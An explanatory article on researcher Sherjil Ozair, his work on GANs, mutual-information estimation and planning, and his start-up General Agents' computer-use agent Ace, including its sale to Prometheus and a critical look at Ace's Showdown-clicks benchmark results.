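# Sherjil Ozair on AGI timelines and general computer-use agents

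## Who is Sherjil Ozair, and what was General Agents?

Sherjil Ozair is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded General Agents, a San Francisco company that built Ace, an AI agent that operated a personal computer with the mouse and keyboard. Before that, he worked on generative models and planning at the Université de Montréal and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He and seven others wrote the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic data by training against another that learns to distinguish real data from generated data. In 2025, Project Prometheus, an AI company led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, bought General Agents, and Ozair joined Project Prometheus.

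Ozair's views on agents are of interest because he founded a company based on them. General Agents worked on the premise that a model trained on recordings of people using their computers could learn to operate ordinary software much as they do. His conclusions from the attempt would be useful to anyone trying to judge how soon AI will take over office work. He has said little in public about when general AI will arrive, so much of the evidence for his views has to come from his research and his company's product.

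### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. People define it differently, which affects their AGI timelines, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who would settle for a system that matches experts at mathematics and programming will name an earlier year than someone who also wants it to run an accounts department for a year without supervision, even if they agree about the technology.

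A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The agent receives an instruction, such as to copy some addresses into a spreadsheet, and a picture of the screen. A model picks an action, such as a left click at a particular point, the computer carries it out, and the resulting screen becomes the next input. In a survey of the field, Sager and co-authors use a broader definition that includes agents that read a web page's HTML instead of a screenshot and agents that run code instead of moving a mouse. Ace fit the narrower definition because it looked at the screen and used the mouse and keyboard.

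The attraction of doing it that way is reach. Software usually needs a purpose-built connection before another program can drive it, and plenty of software has none, but nearly all of it has a window that a person can look at and click on. An agent that can use the window can in principle use the program. This is also the link to AGI timelines, since a great deal of paid intellectual work goes through a screen, and an agent able to handle any software would open much of that work to whatever model sits behind it. (In principle, again. Finding the right button is a different skill from knowing whether to press it.)

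Two training methods matter for Ozair's work. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action a person took in a recorded situation. If s is what was on the screen, a is what the person did next, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that action, training adjusts the model to raise the sum of log π(a | s) over all the recordings. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error and needs no recordings. The model acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training adjusts the model to raise its expected total reward.

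A model trained by behaviour cloning picks up its demonstrators' habits, including their detours. One commenter raised this concern with Ozair on the forum Hacker News, where huerne had posted *Ace*, a link to the product. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find a shorter route than any demonstrator took, but it needs many attempts and a reliable way to score them, and an attempt on a live computer may send a real email. Ozair explained in the same thread that General Agents used recordings. Its training staff captured their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes, and the company turned these into behaviour-cloning data.

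### From Delhi to DeepMind

The affiliations on Ozair's papers are the best guide to his early career. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) notes in a footnote that he was visiting the Université de Montréal from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. By March 2019, he was affiliated with both Mila, the Montreal AI institute associated with the university, and Google Brain, then a research group separate from DeepMind. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a new way of learning from unlabelled data, lists both affiliations. Mila's page for him, *Sherjil Ozair*, now lists him among its alumni.

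*Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, a 2021 conference paper by Ozair, Li and colleagues on planning in uncertain environments, indicates that Ozair's next move was to DeepMind. He shares his first affiliation mark with all five co-authors, including Aäron van den Oord, who had already appeared as a DeepMind researcher on the 2019 paper, and Ioannis Antonoglou, a DeepMind researcher who was later part of Ozair's first attempt at a start-up. Only Ozair has a second mark, most likely for Montreal. Later press reports also call him a former DeepMind researcher, so he clearly worked there, though the months in which he started and left are harder to establish.

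The evidence that Ozair worked at Tesla is thinner. Happenstance's *Sherjil Ozair*, a networking-site profile that reads as if software compiled it, says he went from DeepMind to a brief research role at Tesla connected with Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system, and then to General Agents. It also says he took his doctorate at the Université de Montréal, with Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio among his advisers and collaborators. This fits the papers well, since both men were his co-authors in 2014 and Bengio was again in 2019. No paper supports the Tesla job in this way, and press reports on the sale of General Agents don't mention it. He probably did work there, since the profile appears to draw on his own website, but how long he stayed and what he did are unclear.

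Ozair first planned to start a different company. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Antonoglou had left DeepMind to start an AI agent business with two former colleagues, Ozair and Misha Laskin, and that the three had begun raising money. Antonoglou and Laskin went on to found Reflection AI. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with Laskin, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, the host introduced him and Antonoglou as co-founders and did not mention Ozair. So Ozair parted from the other two at some point, and none of the three seems to have publicly explained why.

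The Decoder's story calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, and General Agents released Ace in April 2025. If General Agents came after the plan with Antonoglou and Laskin, Ozair founded it between that story and Ace's release, most likely in 2024.

### General Agents

Ozair co-founded General Agents with William Guss, who had held a research post at OpenAI. Ozair introduced himself on Hacker News as "the founder and CEO", but press accounts name both men as founders. A company job advertisement, *Product Engineer Job at Generalagents in San Francisco*, described General Agents as "an applied research lab" with a mission "to liberate humanity from digital labor". The company belongs in a discussion of AGI because this mission concerns work in general, although the advertisement contains no claims about AGI and no timeline.

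In the same advertisement, General Agents listed "large-scale data operations" among its team's skills, along with machine learning and reinforcement learning. That makes sense for a business that relied on recordings of people using software. It wanted product engineers who knew VNC and RDP, two standard protocols for seeing and controlling one computer from another. They would build the interfaces through which staff and outside users worked with Ace.

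General Agents released Ace as a research preview, an early version that the public could try and that the company expected to fail sometimes. On its product page, *Intelligence. On your computer*, the company called Ace "a computer autopilot", said it was trained on more than a million tasks, and showed examples of its mistakes beside the charts in which it beat its rivals. The company also offered the underlying models to selected partners through a developer platform. Ozair was also looking for business customers. When a Hacker News user asked about in-house Java applications at a finance firm, he said building custom agents for little-known software would be "quite easy" and invited enquiries by email.

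A company that can teach its agent any program by recording a few people using it can sell that agent almost anywhere. But an agent that needs new recordings for each unfamiliar program is general in a weaker sense than the company's name suggests, because its generality comes partly from a training process that relies on people, and only partly from the model.

### The sale to Prometheus

Project Prometheus apparently bought General Agents in June 2025, about two months after Ace's release. The deal closed shortly after Ozair attended an AI event that Bajaj had hosted. Wired broke the news on 26 November, and SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) summarized the main points the same day. Both founders moved to Prometheus with some other employees, and the whole group was described as a "handful".

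The price was not disclosed. Çıtak (2025) gives the same account a day later in *Jeff Bezos’s AI just bought an agent that can control your PC*, but states as fact that the deal closed in June, which SiliconANGLE had reported only as a belief. Both articles rely on Wired's reporting, so the second is not independent confirmation.

The secrecy is less surprising given that the buyer, Project Prometheus, had itself been secret until the New York Times revealed it the week before. Fortune (2025), citing the Times, reported that the company had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from Bezos, and would build AI for engineering and manufacturing in computers, cars and aerospace. Bajaj had earlier co-founded Verily, Alphabet's life-sciences company. Prometheus had more than 100 employees by the time the sale became public.

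SiliconANGLE suggests that a company interested in factories might want a program that clicks through booking forms because of the type of model behind it. In a job posting, General Agents described its models as "video-language-action" models, which take in video and an instruction in words and output an action. Ace's actions were clicks and keystrokes. Researchers mostly use the design for robots, where the action is a movement of an arm or a gripper, so a team that had trained such models for the desktop might do the same for the factory floor. Çıtak repeats the idea with more confidence, saying it "appears" to be a key factor in the deal.

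The guess is reasonable, but it comes from the press, not from either company. It also overlooks how little of Ace itself would transfer to robots. A record of someone's mouse movements contains nothing about weight or friction, and a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a part. The method would transfer, along with the people who had practised it. That method involves collecting demonstrations in bulk, matching video with actions, and training a model that responds fast enough to be useful. Both founders moved, which fits that reading.

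Another possibility is that an agent could do part of an engineer's job directly, without robots. Engineers who design cars and rockets spend much of their day in desktop drawing and simulation programs, which a computer-use agent could operate. This is also conjecture, though what Prometheus has since made public about its aims makes it somewhat more plausible than it would have seemed in November 2025.

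In June 2026 the company, by then known simply as Prometheus, raised $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion (Mouhsine, 2026, *Jeff Bezos’ Prometheus Raises $12B to Build an “AI Engineer” for the Physical World*). This was nearly twice the sum the Times had reported seven months earlier and, if the valuation includes the new money, bought the investors roughly 29 percent of the company. Prometheus said its goal was an "artificial general engineer". The phrase narrows AGI to a system that is versatile within the work of designing and making physical things. Deutscher (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*, also emphasizes engineering.

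Only part of Prometheus's plan for getting there is public. SiliconANGLE, citing the Times report, wrote that the company planned to train models much as Periodic Labs does. Periodic Labs is a start-up building a laboratory where robots run scientific experiments and the results become training data. This approach is closer to trial and error in the physical world. If Prometheus has kept to the plan, Ozair now works for a company whose main source of data differs from the recordings of office workers he chose for Ace.

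The November 2025 reports place Ozair at Prometheus but give no job title. No later public statement about his role, from him or the company, has come to light, so it is hard to tell whether he still works there or on what. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Çıtak reports whether Prometheus kept Ace running, shut it down or took its models for internal use, and there is no sign of a successor under the General Agents name.

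## What did his research show before he founded the company?

Before General Agents, Ozair worked mainly on how neural networks can learn from unlabelled data and how programs can plan when they can't be sure what will happen next. The papers he was leading by 2019 are a better guide to his thinking than his most famous paper, from 2014, on which he was the sixth of eight authors.

### Generative adversarial networks

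A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new ones that could have belonged to the set. Most methods available in 2014 relied on probability calculations that were too expensive to do exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues got round them with their two competing networks. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample. The discriminator, D, takes a sample x and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow's team compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity:

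min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples and the second is over noise. Training adjusts D to make V large, so D learns to give real examples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. Training also adjusts G to make V small. G affects only the second average, so it improves by producing samples that D classifies as real.

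Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. A particular x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, where p_data(x) is how probable x is in the real data and p_g(x) how probable it is in the generator's output. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image appears three times as often in the real data as in the generator's output, the best value for D is 3/4. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they match. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and D's best output is then 1/2 for every image.

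That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and Goodfellow's team updated D once for each update of G. They also found that a poor generator learns almost nothing when the discriminator confidently rejects its samples, so they suggested training G to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. They warned that if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it can turn many noise inputs into the same output, a failure now called mode collapse.

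The first results were decent but not spectacular. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the adversarial networks scored 225 on an estimate of the probability the model assigns to unseen test images, against 214 for the best rival. On a set of face images they scored 2,057, and a rival scored 2,110. The team cautioned that the estimate was noisy and worked poorly for high-dimensional data such as images, and claimed only that their samples were competitive. The paper became influential later, and the NeurIPS conference gave it a Test of Time award in 2024, when it had more than 85,000 citations, according to Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*.

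It is unclear how much of this work was Ozair's, because the paper does not state who did what. The fullest account of its origin comes from Goodfellow's interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. Goodfellow recalled proposing the idea during an argument at a going-away party in Montreal, adapting code from an earlier paper that night and getting recognizable digits on the first run. He then emailed the laboratory to ask who wanted to write a paper with him, and the group spent two weeks on it. He said all the co-authors "made important contributions" but did not describe Ozair's.

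So the idea was Goodfellow's, and Ozair helped turn a working prototype into a paper quickly. This is a credential, but it is only weak evidence of Ozair's own research judgement. The method is also no longer the leading one for generating images. Goodfellow told Bauman that simpler approaches had overtaken it, partly because training one network inside the training of another is awkward.

### Measuring what two things have in common

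A discriminator learns how two sets of samples differ. In 2018 Ozair and others at Montreal used a similar network to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = E[log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if X and Y were independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Independent quantities have zero mutual information. If X is equally likely to be any of 256 things and can be identified exactly from Y, the mutual information is 8 bits, since 2 to the power of 8 is 256. Researchers care about mutual information because a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers, called a representation, should keep as much useful information as it can.

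The trouble is that the formula needs the probabilities, and in practice one has only samples. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, a paper with Ozair as fourth of seven authors, proposed an estimator called MINE. It uses a network T that gives every pair (x, y) a score, and it relies on an inequality that holds for any T:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[T(x, y)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(x, y)]

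The first average is over pairs that occurred together. The second is over pairs made by shuffling the y's so that each x is matched with a y from a different pair. Training adjusts T to raise the right-hand side, which reaches the true value at the best possible T.

Belghazi and colleagues first tried MINE on artificial data with known answers. It was accurate with two variables, and with twenty-dimensional ones it clearly beat an older nearest-neighbour method. They then used it to counter mode collapse by rewarding a generator for keeping high mutual information between its output and part of its input noise. Each test image combined three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. An ordinary adversarial network produced 99 of them, while one trained with MINE produced all 1,000, as did PacGAN, a rival published the year before. In a digit-recognition test, MINE cut the error rate from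 1.38 percent to 1.01 percent, although the nearest competitor reached 1.06 percent with the same kind of added noise.

A year later, Ozair co-wrote a paper that criticized MINE. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that MINE's estimates are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true mutual information. The inequality above involves the logarithm of a true average, but MINE has to use the average of a limited sample. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, so MINE subtracts too little, which pushes its estimate up, while an imperfect T pulls the estimate down. A user can't tell which error is larger. The paper did justify one part of MINE, a correction to its training procedure for which MINE's inventors had given only a loose argument.

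### Why 256 samples can't measure more than 8 bits

Another estimator had become more popular by then. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals had introduced in 2018, works like an identity parade. Take K real pairs. For each x, the network scores its true partner and the other K − 1 y's, and the estimate is the average over all the x's of

log[ exp f(x_i, y_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j exp f(x_i, y_j) ) ]

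where f is the network's score. The estimate is steady from one batch to the next, which is why people like it, but it has a ceiling. The sum in the denominator includes the true pair's own term, and every other term is positive. The denominator is therefore at least 1/K of the numerator, the ratio is at most K, and the estimate can't exceed log K. A perfect network with unlimited training hits the same ceiling. With 256 samples it is 8 bits. To measure 20 bits you would need 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576 samples, and every further bit doubles the number.

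Poole and colleagues proved that the CPC estimate is a true lower bound, which its inventors had shown only approximately. They also proposed a compromise with an adjustable setting α between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate's upper limit log(K/α) with K samples. Setting α to 1/16 raises the limit for 256 samples from 8 bits to 12, but makes the estimate vary more.

CPC underestimates mutual information even when the true value is below the log K ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculated the shortfall in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, four samples should be just enough under the log K rule, but the estimate can't exceed about 1.19 bits. With 64 samples, it reaches at most about 1.93 bits.

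### The Wasserstein dependency measure

In 2019, Ozair and colleagues argued that this measurement problem also affects what a network learns. If CPC can't measure more than a certain amount of shared information, training on it doesn't push a network to capture the rest. In video, for example, the information that one frame carries about the next grows with the number of objects in the scene, but a network can match frames correctly using only a few of them. Its representation then leaves out most of the scene.

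Their second argument doesn't depend on sample sizes. Mutual information doesn't measure how far apart two things are, so a tiny difference between two images counts as much as a large one if it reliably tells them apart. A powerful network can find one such difference, amplify it and stop learning.

Their remedy was to measure dependence by distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if probability were earth and work were the amount moved times how far it travels. The Wasserstein dependency measure is that distance between the real pairs and the shuffled pairs:

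I_W(X; Y) = W( p(x, y), p(x) p(y) )

Nobody can compute this directly for images. An equivalent form considers only functions whose output changes no faster than their input, and finds the function f with the largest gap between its average on real pairs and its average on shuffled ones. The restriction on f, called a Lipschitz constraint, stops a network from exaggerating a tiny difference. In practice, the team kept CPC's objective and added the constraint, using a penalty that other researchers had devised for adversarial networks. They called the result Wasserstein predictive coding (WPC).

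The main experiment used handwritten characters from several alphabets. Each x was an image of one or more characters, and its partner y showed the next character of each alphabet. This let the team set the mutual information exactly. One character from a 55-letter alphabet allows 55 possibilities, adding a second from a 52-letter alphabet raises that to 2,860, and adding a third raises it to 137,280. The training set stayed at 50,000 pairs. In theory, problems should arise once the possibilities outnumber the training pairs, because by another result the team adapted, no reliable lower bound on mutual information computed from n samples can exceed log n. The team graded each representation by how well a simple linear classifier could identify the characters from it.

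CPC did almost perfectly with one and two characters and much worse with three, as predicted. WPC declined more gradually and stayed ahead. With nine characters, the mutual information was 34.43 nats, or about 50 bits, so a reliable estimate would need about 900 trillion samples. Neither method came close to a perfect score there, though WPC did significantly better. WPC also depended less on batch size, reaching its best performance with batches of 32, while CPC kept improving as batches grew.

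WPC's advantage over CPC shrank on photographs. The team cut celebrity portraits in half and treated the two sides as a pair. WPC scored 0.87 with both types of network they tried, and CPC scored 0.85 with one and 0.82 with the other. They acknowledged that their penalty only approximates the constraint and might not work well on complex tasks.

I find the case for WPC stronger than the case for the sample-size explanation. Adding a third character makes the problem harder in every way, so a drop at that point fits the explanation without proving it. Later work by Ryu and colleagues weakens the explanation. They fixed CPC so that it estimated mutual information accurately, but the representations did no better on downstream tasks. If the ceiling on the estimate had held the representations back, the fix should have helped. This result doesn't undermine the argument that networks rely on one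 easy difference.

### Planning around what the world might do

Ozair's co-authors on his 2021 paper on planning included all three inventors of CPC. The work started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to look ahead. MuZero's model assumes that each action has one definite result, which is wrong when chance, hidden information or another player affects the outcome. Ozair and his colleagues wanted a planner that could consider several possible results of each action.

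They first trained an encoder network to label the result of each action. It takes in everything up to the present, the action taken and the state that followed, and represents the new state with an entry from a fixed list called a codebook. The entries have no preassigned meanings. A decoder network then reconstructs the new state from that code, the history and the action. Since the decoder already has the history and the action, the code only needs to carry what they don't determine, which in chess is the opponent's reply.

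A second network, the transition model, learns from recorded games to continue a game as a sequence of alternating actions and codes. At each point it predicts which action a player would take or which code would follow, and how well the game is likely to turn out.

The planner then searches a tree that branches on both. When it is the agent's turn, the search follows the action a with the highest value of

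Q(s, a) + P(a | s) U(s, a)

where Q is the average outcome found so far, P is the transition model's prediction and U is a bonus that shrinks each time the search revisits that action. Good moves and neglected moves both get attention. When it is the environment's turn, the search picks a code k by the same rule, with one change. If the environment is an opponent, Q gets a minus sign, so the search prepares for the replies that hurt most. If the environment is indifferent, the search drops Q altogether and visits codes roughly as often as the model expects them to occur. After each pass, the search updates the averages along the path it took.

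Chess was a good test because the team could hide the opponent from the planner. In their version, which they called single-player chess, the planner is given only its own moves and the positions it faces, so it can't list the opponent's legal replies as it could in ordinary chess. They trained on about 3.5 million recorded games and had each agent play 200 games, half as white and half as black, against the chess engine Stockfish 10 at various strengths. The agents could run up to 1,200 simulations per move.

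MuZero played much worse when it couldn't see the opponent's moves. More simulations made it worse still, because it searched deeper into a future based on a wrong assumption. Tripling its training didn't fix the problem. The new planner, with the same restricted view, played about as well as the MuZero that could see both sides' moves, and the two were evenly matched head to head.

This MuZero learned from a fixed set of human games, so the result doesn't show how the new planner compares with the full version, which improves by playing itself. The planner matched this MuZero only when the team set the search to treat the environment as hostile. With the indifferent setting it did worse, and extra simulations didn't seem to help. The team attributed this to the model having learned the replies of ordinary human players, who don't play like Stockfish.

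The second experiment moved to DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D maze in which an agent collects apples. The data came from about 101 million episodes played by another AI agent. After seeing 16 frames of an unfamiliar episode, the model generated 1,000 possible continuations up to frame 128, and the team measured how close the best one came to what actually happened. A simple predictor that gives a single answer did far worse, because it averages all the possible futures into one that matches none of them. The new model did well at both long-range prediction and picture quality, whereas the other models tested did better at one only by doing worse at the other. The team tested only prediction in this experiment and didn't report any agent using the model to find apples, so the evidence that the planning works comes from chess.

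Ozair was also the third of five authors on the follow-up, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, whose method researchers usually call Stochastic MuZero. The first author was Antonoglou, Ozair's would-be start-up partner.

### What this work shares with Ace

The chess planner overlaps most clearly with Ace in its data. It learned from records of human games, and part of its training was behaviour cloning, as Ace's was. The 2021 paper also raised a difficulty that any computer-use agent faces, since some environments offer millions of possible actions. A standard high-definition screen has about two million points to click on. One version of the planner dealt with this by also using codes for the agent's own later moves, and it played chess just as well.

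In the chess experiments, one baseline played the move a human would most likely have made. The planner that Ozair and colleagues built on the same kind of data did better because it looked ahead. Looking ahead requires a way to predict what each action will lead to and a way to tell good outcomes from bad. A chess game ends in a result that can be used to judge moves, but a half-finished expense report has no such result. No known account of Ace describes this kind of search.

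Ozair doesn't appear to have said publicly that any of these papers influenced Ace, and the overlap is too general to show that they did. The 2021 paper is still relevant to Ace because it opens by suggesting that predicting the world "may be a necessary ingredient towards building intelligent agents". An agent trained purely by behaviour cloning needn't predict how the computer will respond. Ozair may have changed his mind by the time he built Ace, or he may have thought that a useful product could work without such predictions.

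## How did Ace work, and how well did it perform?

Ace ran the usual loop of a computer-use agent, choosing one click or keystroke at a time. General Agents published the loop as a short example in its client library, a Python package for developers who wanted to run Ace on a Mac. The example instruction is to star the library's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developer's program passes this instruction to the agent, captures the screen, and then repeats three steps:

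1. Send the latest picture of the screen to the model, which returns one action.
2. End the run if that action is "stop".
3. Otherwise carry out the action on the computer and capture the screen again.

The example stops when the model returns "stop" or after 25 actions, a limit the developer can change. It doesn't check whether the page now has its star, so the run can end with the task unfinished. Each action takes effect as soon as the model picks it. OpenAI designed the model behind its rival agent, Operator, to ask the user before sensitive steps such as entering login details. The Ace example has no such pause, though a developer could have added one before the third step.

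SiliconANGLE described company demonstration clips of Ace editing videos, copying data between applications and booking accommodation. One user in huerne's Hacker News thread complained about the travel booking, saying that running a search and clicking the first result is not "autopilot". This user wanted an agent that would read through dozens of listings and weigh the fees against the location, and expected to have to babysit Ace. The test that General Agents published measured only whether Ace clicked in the right place, not this kind of judgement.

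### Learning from recordings

Ozair gave only an outline of how General Agents turned its staff's recordings into behaviour-cloning data. Each recording contains a screen video and a timed log of mouse and keyboard actions. In principle, a program can pair each click in the log with the video frame just before it, treating the frame as the situation and the click as the answer. The pair also needs an instruction, because the same screen calls for different clicks depending on what the person wants. General Agents didn't explain how it wrote the training instructions, but each test example it released consists of a still from a screen recording, a short instruction such as "react as thumbs up", and the place to click.

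The company didn't say what counted as one of Ace's million-plus training tasks, but the recordings used in its test last from tens of seconds to minutes. If a typical training task took one minute, a million would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work by one person. A start-up could afford that, though it's a lot of work to repeat each time software changes.

Other developers needed far less human effort per example. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, July 2025) describes a Microsoft model that learned to find things on the screen from about 40 million examples. About 60 percent came from screenshots of web pages taken by a program, with descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only 1.4 percent came from people recording themselves. But an agent also has to learn which button to press next, and recordings show this while screenshots show only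 where the buttons are.

Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness on long tasks. Recordings of skilled staff mostly show the screens they reach, so one wrong click can take the agent to a screen unlike any in the recordings, where its next choice is likely to be worse. Recordings that include mistakes and recoveries reduce this problem, so the demonstrators' detours that worried one Hacker News user may have helped Ace.

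General Agents predicted on its product page that Ace would become "more intelligent and capable" as the company added training resources. The page charted accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times a baseline amount of those resources, but gave no unit for the baseline, so an outsider can't work out what the next doubling would have cost. A chart of accuracy also can't fully support the prediction, since a model may learn to click more precisely without getting better at deciding what to do.

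### The Showdown-clicks test

General Agents built its own test, Showdown-clicks, from 5,679 left clicks that people made while doing various tasks on a Mac in late 2024. It released 557 of them in March 2025. A model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must output a click location. The answer counts as correct if it lands inside a box that General Agents drew around the area where a click would work.

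The boxes vary a lot in size. The box for "react as thumbs up" measures 26 by 23 pixels, less than 0.05% of the screen, while the one for "click on + icon for europe" stretches across most of the screen's width. Many instructions name the thing to click, but some require a little inference. For example, "Change number of adults to 3" requires clicking one small button.

These were the main results in early 2025:

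| Model | Correct clicks | 95% confidence interval | Latency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ace-control-medium | 77.56% | 73.97–80.97% | 533 ms (526–541) |
| ace-control-small | 72.89% | 69.12–76.48% | 324 ms (317–331) |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 64.27% | 60.32–68.22% | 6,385 ms (6,208–6,567) |
| UI-TARS-72B | 54.40% | 50.27–58.53% | 1,977 ms (1,961–1,992) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 53.68% | 49.55–57.81% | 9,656 ms (9,559–9,751) |
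| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.78% | 21.18–28.37% | 3,790 ms (3,735–3,847) |

On the 557 public examples, ace-control-medium got 432 right, Operator 358 and Claude 299. The accuracy intervals show how much a score might change with a different sample of clicks. The smaller Ace model's interval is entirely above Operator's but overlaps the medium model's, so the evidence that the medium model clicked better than the small one is weaker.

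To do well on the test, a model has to identify the right item to click and give its coordinates. GPT-4o scored 5.21 percent on its own and 51.71 percent with OmniParser V2, a tool that finds and labels the items on a screen, so it could often identify the right item but not give its coordinates. Microsoft's model had the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 62.5 percent on Showdown-clicks by itself and 73.9 percent when o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, first described the target in detail. Ace apparently combined both skills in one model, which answered in about half a second.

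Scoring by box can also reject clicks that would have worked. For example, a shop page may link to a product from both its picture and its name, while the box surrounds only one. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by carrying out three models' clicks on two working websites. About one in five of the rejected clicks correctly followed the instruction on a code-sharing site, and about one in three did on an online shop. In a separate check of screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, the share was only 6.4 percent.

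Their study didn't cover Ace, but it gives a rough sense of how much Ace's score could change. Ace-control-medium missed 125 boxes. If 6.4 percent of those misses should have counted as correct, its accuracy would rise to about 79 percent. If a third should have, it would rise to about 85 percent. Its rivals' scores would rise too, so the ranking would change less than the scores.

### Speed

Ace's lead in speed was larger than its lead in accuracy. Ace-control-medium answered about 12 times as fast as Operator and 18 times as fast as Claude. General Agents cautioned that latency depends on the provider, demand, hardware and location, and that it couldn't observe most of these for models it didn't run. It ran Ace on its own system but accessed Operator and Claude through their makers' systems. Claude also took time to write out its reasoning before acting, because of the mode it ran in. These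 differences make the exact ratios unreliable, but a slow connection is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly six seconds per click.

Harsha Abegunasekara, who ran a rival start-up, told Wired that Ace was "light speed" and that rivals hadn't matched it despite months of work, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *General Agents’ Ace*. The remark is second-hand and not backed by a measurement, but a competitor had little reason to flatter Ace. It's less clear how General Agents made Ace so fast. A Hacker News user asked Ozair about this and guessed that the model was small, but the thread contains no reply.

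### What happens over ten clicks

A click accuracy of 77.56 percent sounds high until a task needs several clicks. Suppose a task takes ten, each has the same chance of success, and one miss ruins everything. The chance of getting through is

0.7756^10 ≈ 0.079

or about 8 percent. At Operator's accuracy it is about 1.2 percent. Ace would spend about 5 seconds choosing its ten clicks and Operator about 64. To finish such a task nine times in ten, an agent would need to get about 99 percent of its clicks right.

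This calculation doesn't fit real tasks, because an agent sees the screen again after every action and may notice a missed click. If Ace could retry each missed click once with the same odds, each step would succeed with probability 1 − 0.2244², or about 95 percent, and all ten would succeed about 60 percent of the time. The retries would add little more than a second, so speed can improve accuracy by giving an agent time to fix its mistakes. But the agent has to notice a mistake and be able to undo it. If it misunderstood the instruction, it will probably click the same wrong thing again.

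The calculation also assumes that clicks succeed or fail independently, whereas an agent is likely to do consistently well in a familiar program and consistently badly in an unfamiliar one. If Ace clicked correctly 95 percent of the time in the familiar half of its tasks and about 60 percent of the time in the other half, its average would still be 77.56 percent, but it would get through ten clicks without a miss about 30 percent of the time. Nearly all of those successes would come from the familiar half. Ace could therefore have been fairly dependable for users who stayed with familiar programs, even if others found it useless.

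Real tasks are also harder than the calculation suggests because they involve typing, scrolling and dragging, which Showdown-clicks leaves out, and because the agent has to work out what to click next, which the test's instructions mostly specify.

### How much depended on the prompt?

Ben Anderson, who blogs as andersonbcdefg, found a problem with the company's comparison when he used its test in his own work. General Agents had reported a score of 24.78 percent for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, which has 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. When Anderson tested the 3-billion-parameter version, it scored about 50 percent.

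Anderson attributed the difference mainly to the prompt. General Agents had apparently adapted its prompt from an official Qwen example, which lets the model choose among actions such as scrolling, waiting, dragging and typing. Anderson's prompt allowed only clicks, stated the image size, and asked for the answer in a format that seemed to suit the model. He expected some people to call this cheating, and replied that the benchmark is a clicking test. He didn't accuse General Agents of doing anything unreasonable, and he described Ace as very fast and capable.

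Other published scores support him. In *Holo models*, H Company, which develops computer-use models, reports that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scores 50.3 percent on Showdown-clicks, almost exactly what Anderson found. The 72-billion version scores 41.0, well above General Agents' figure but still below the much smaller model. The larger model scores higher on all five other clicking tests in the same comparison. Something about Showdown-clicks, or how people run it, seems to lower the large Qwen's score in particular, and even 41.0 may be too low.

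Reported scores also differ for UI-TARS, a model made for operating computers, as they do for Qwen. General Agents gave UI-TARS-72B 54.4 percent, while Zhang and colleagues got 66.1 percent from a version with 7 billion parameters. They also measured a later version, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, at 67.2 percent, but H Company lists the same model at 58.0. *Holo1.5* explains that H Company ran some of its comparison scores itself and took others from earlier reports. The nine-point gap for one model on one test is larger than most of the confidence intervals in General Agents' results, and those intervals don't account for the choice of prompt.

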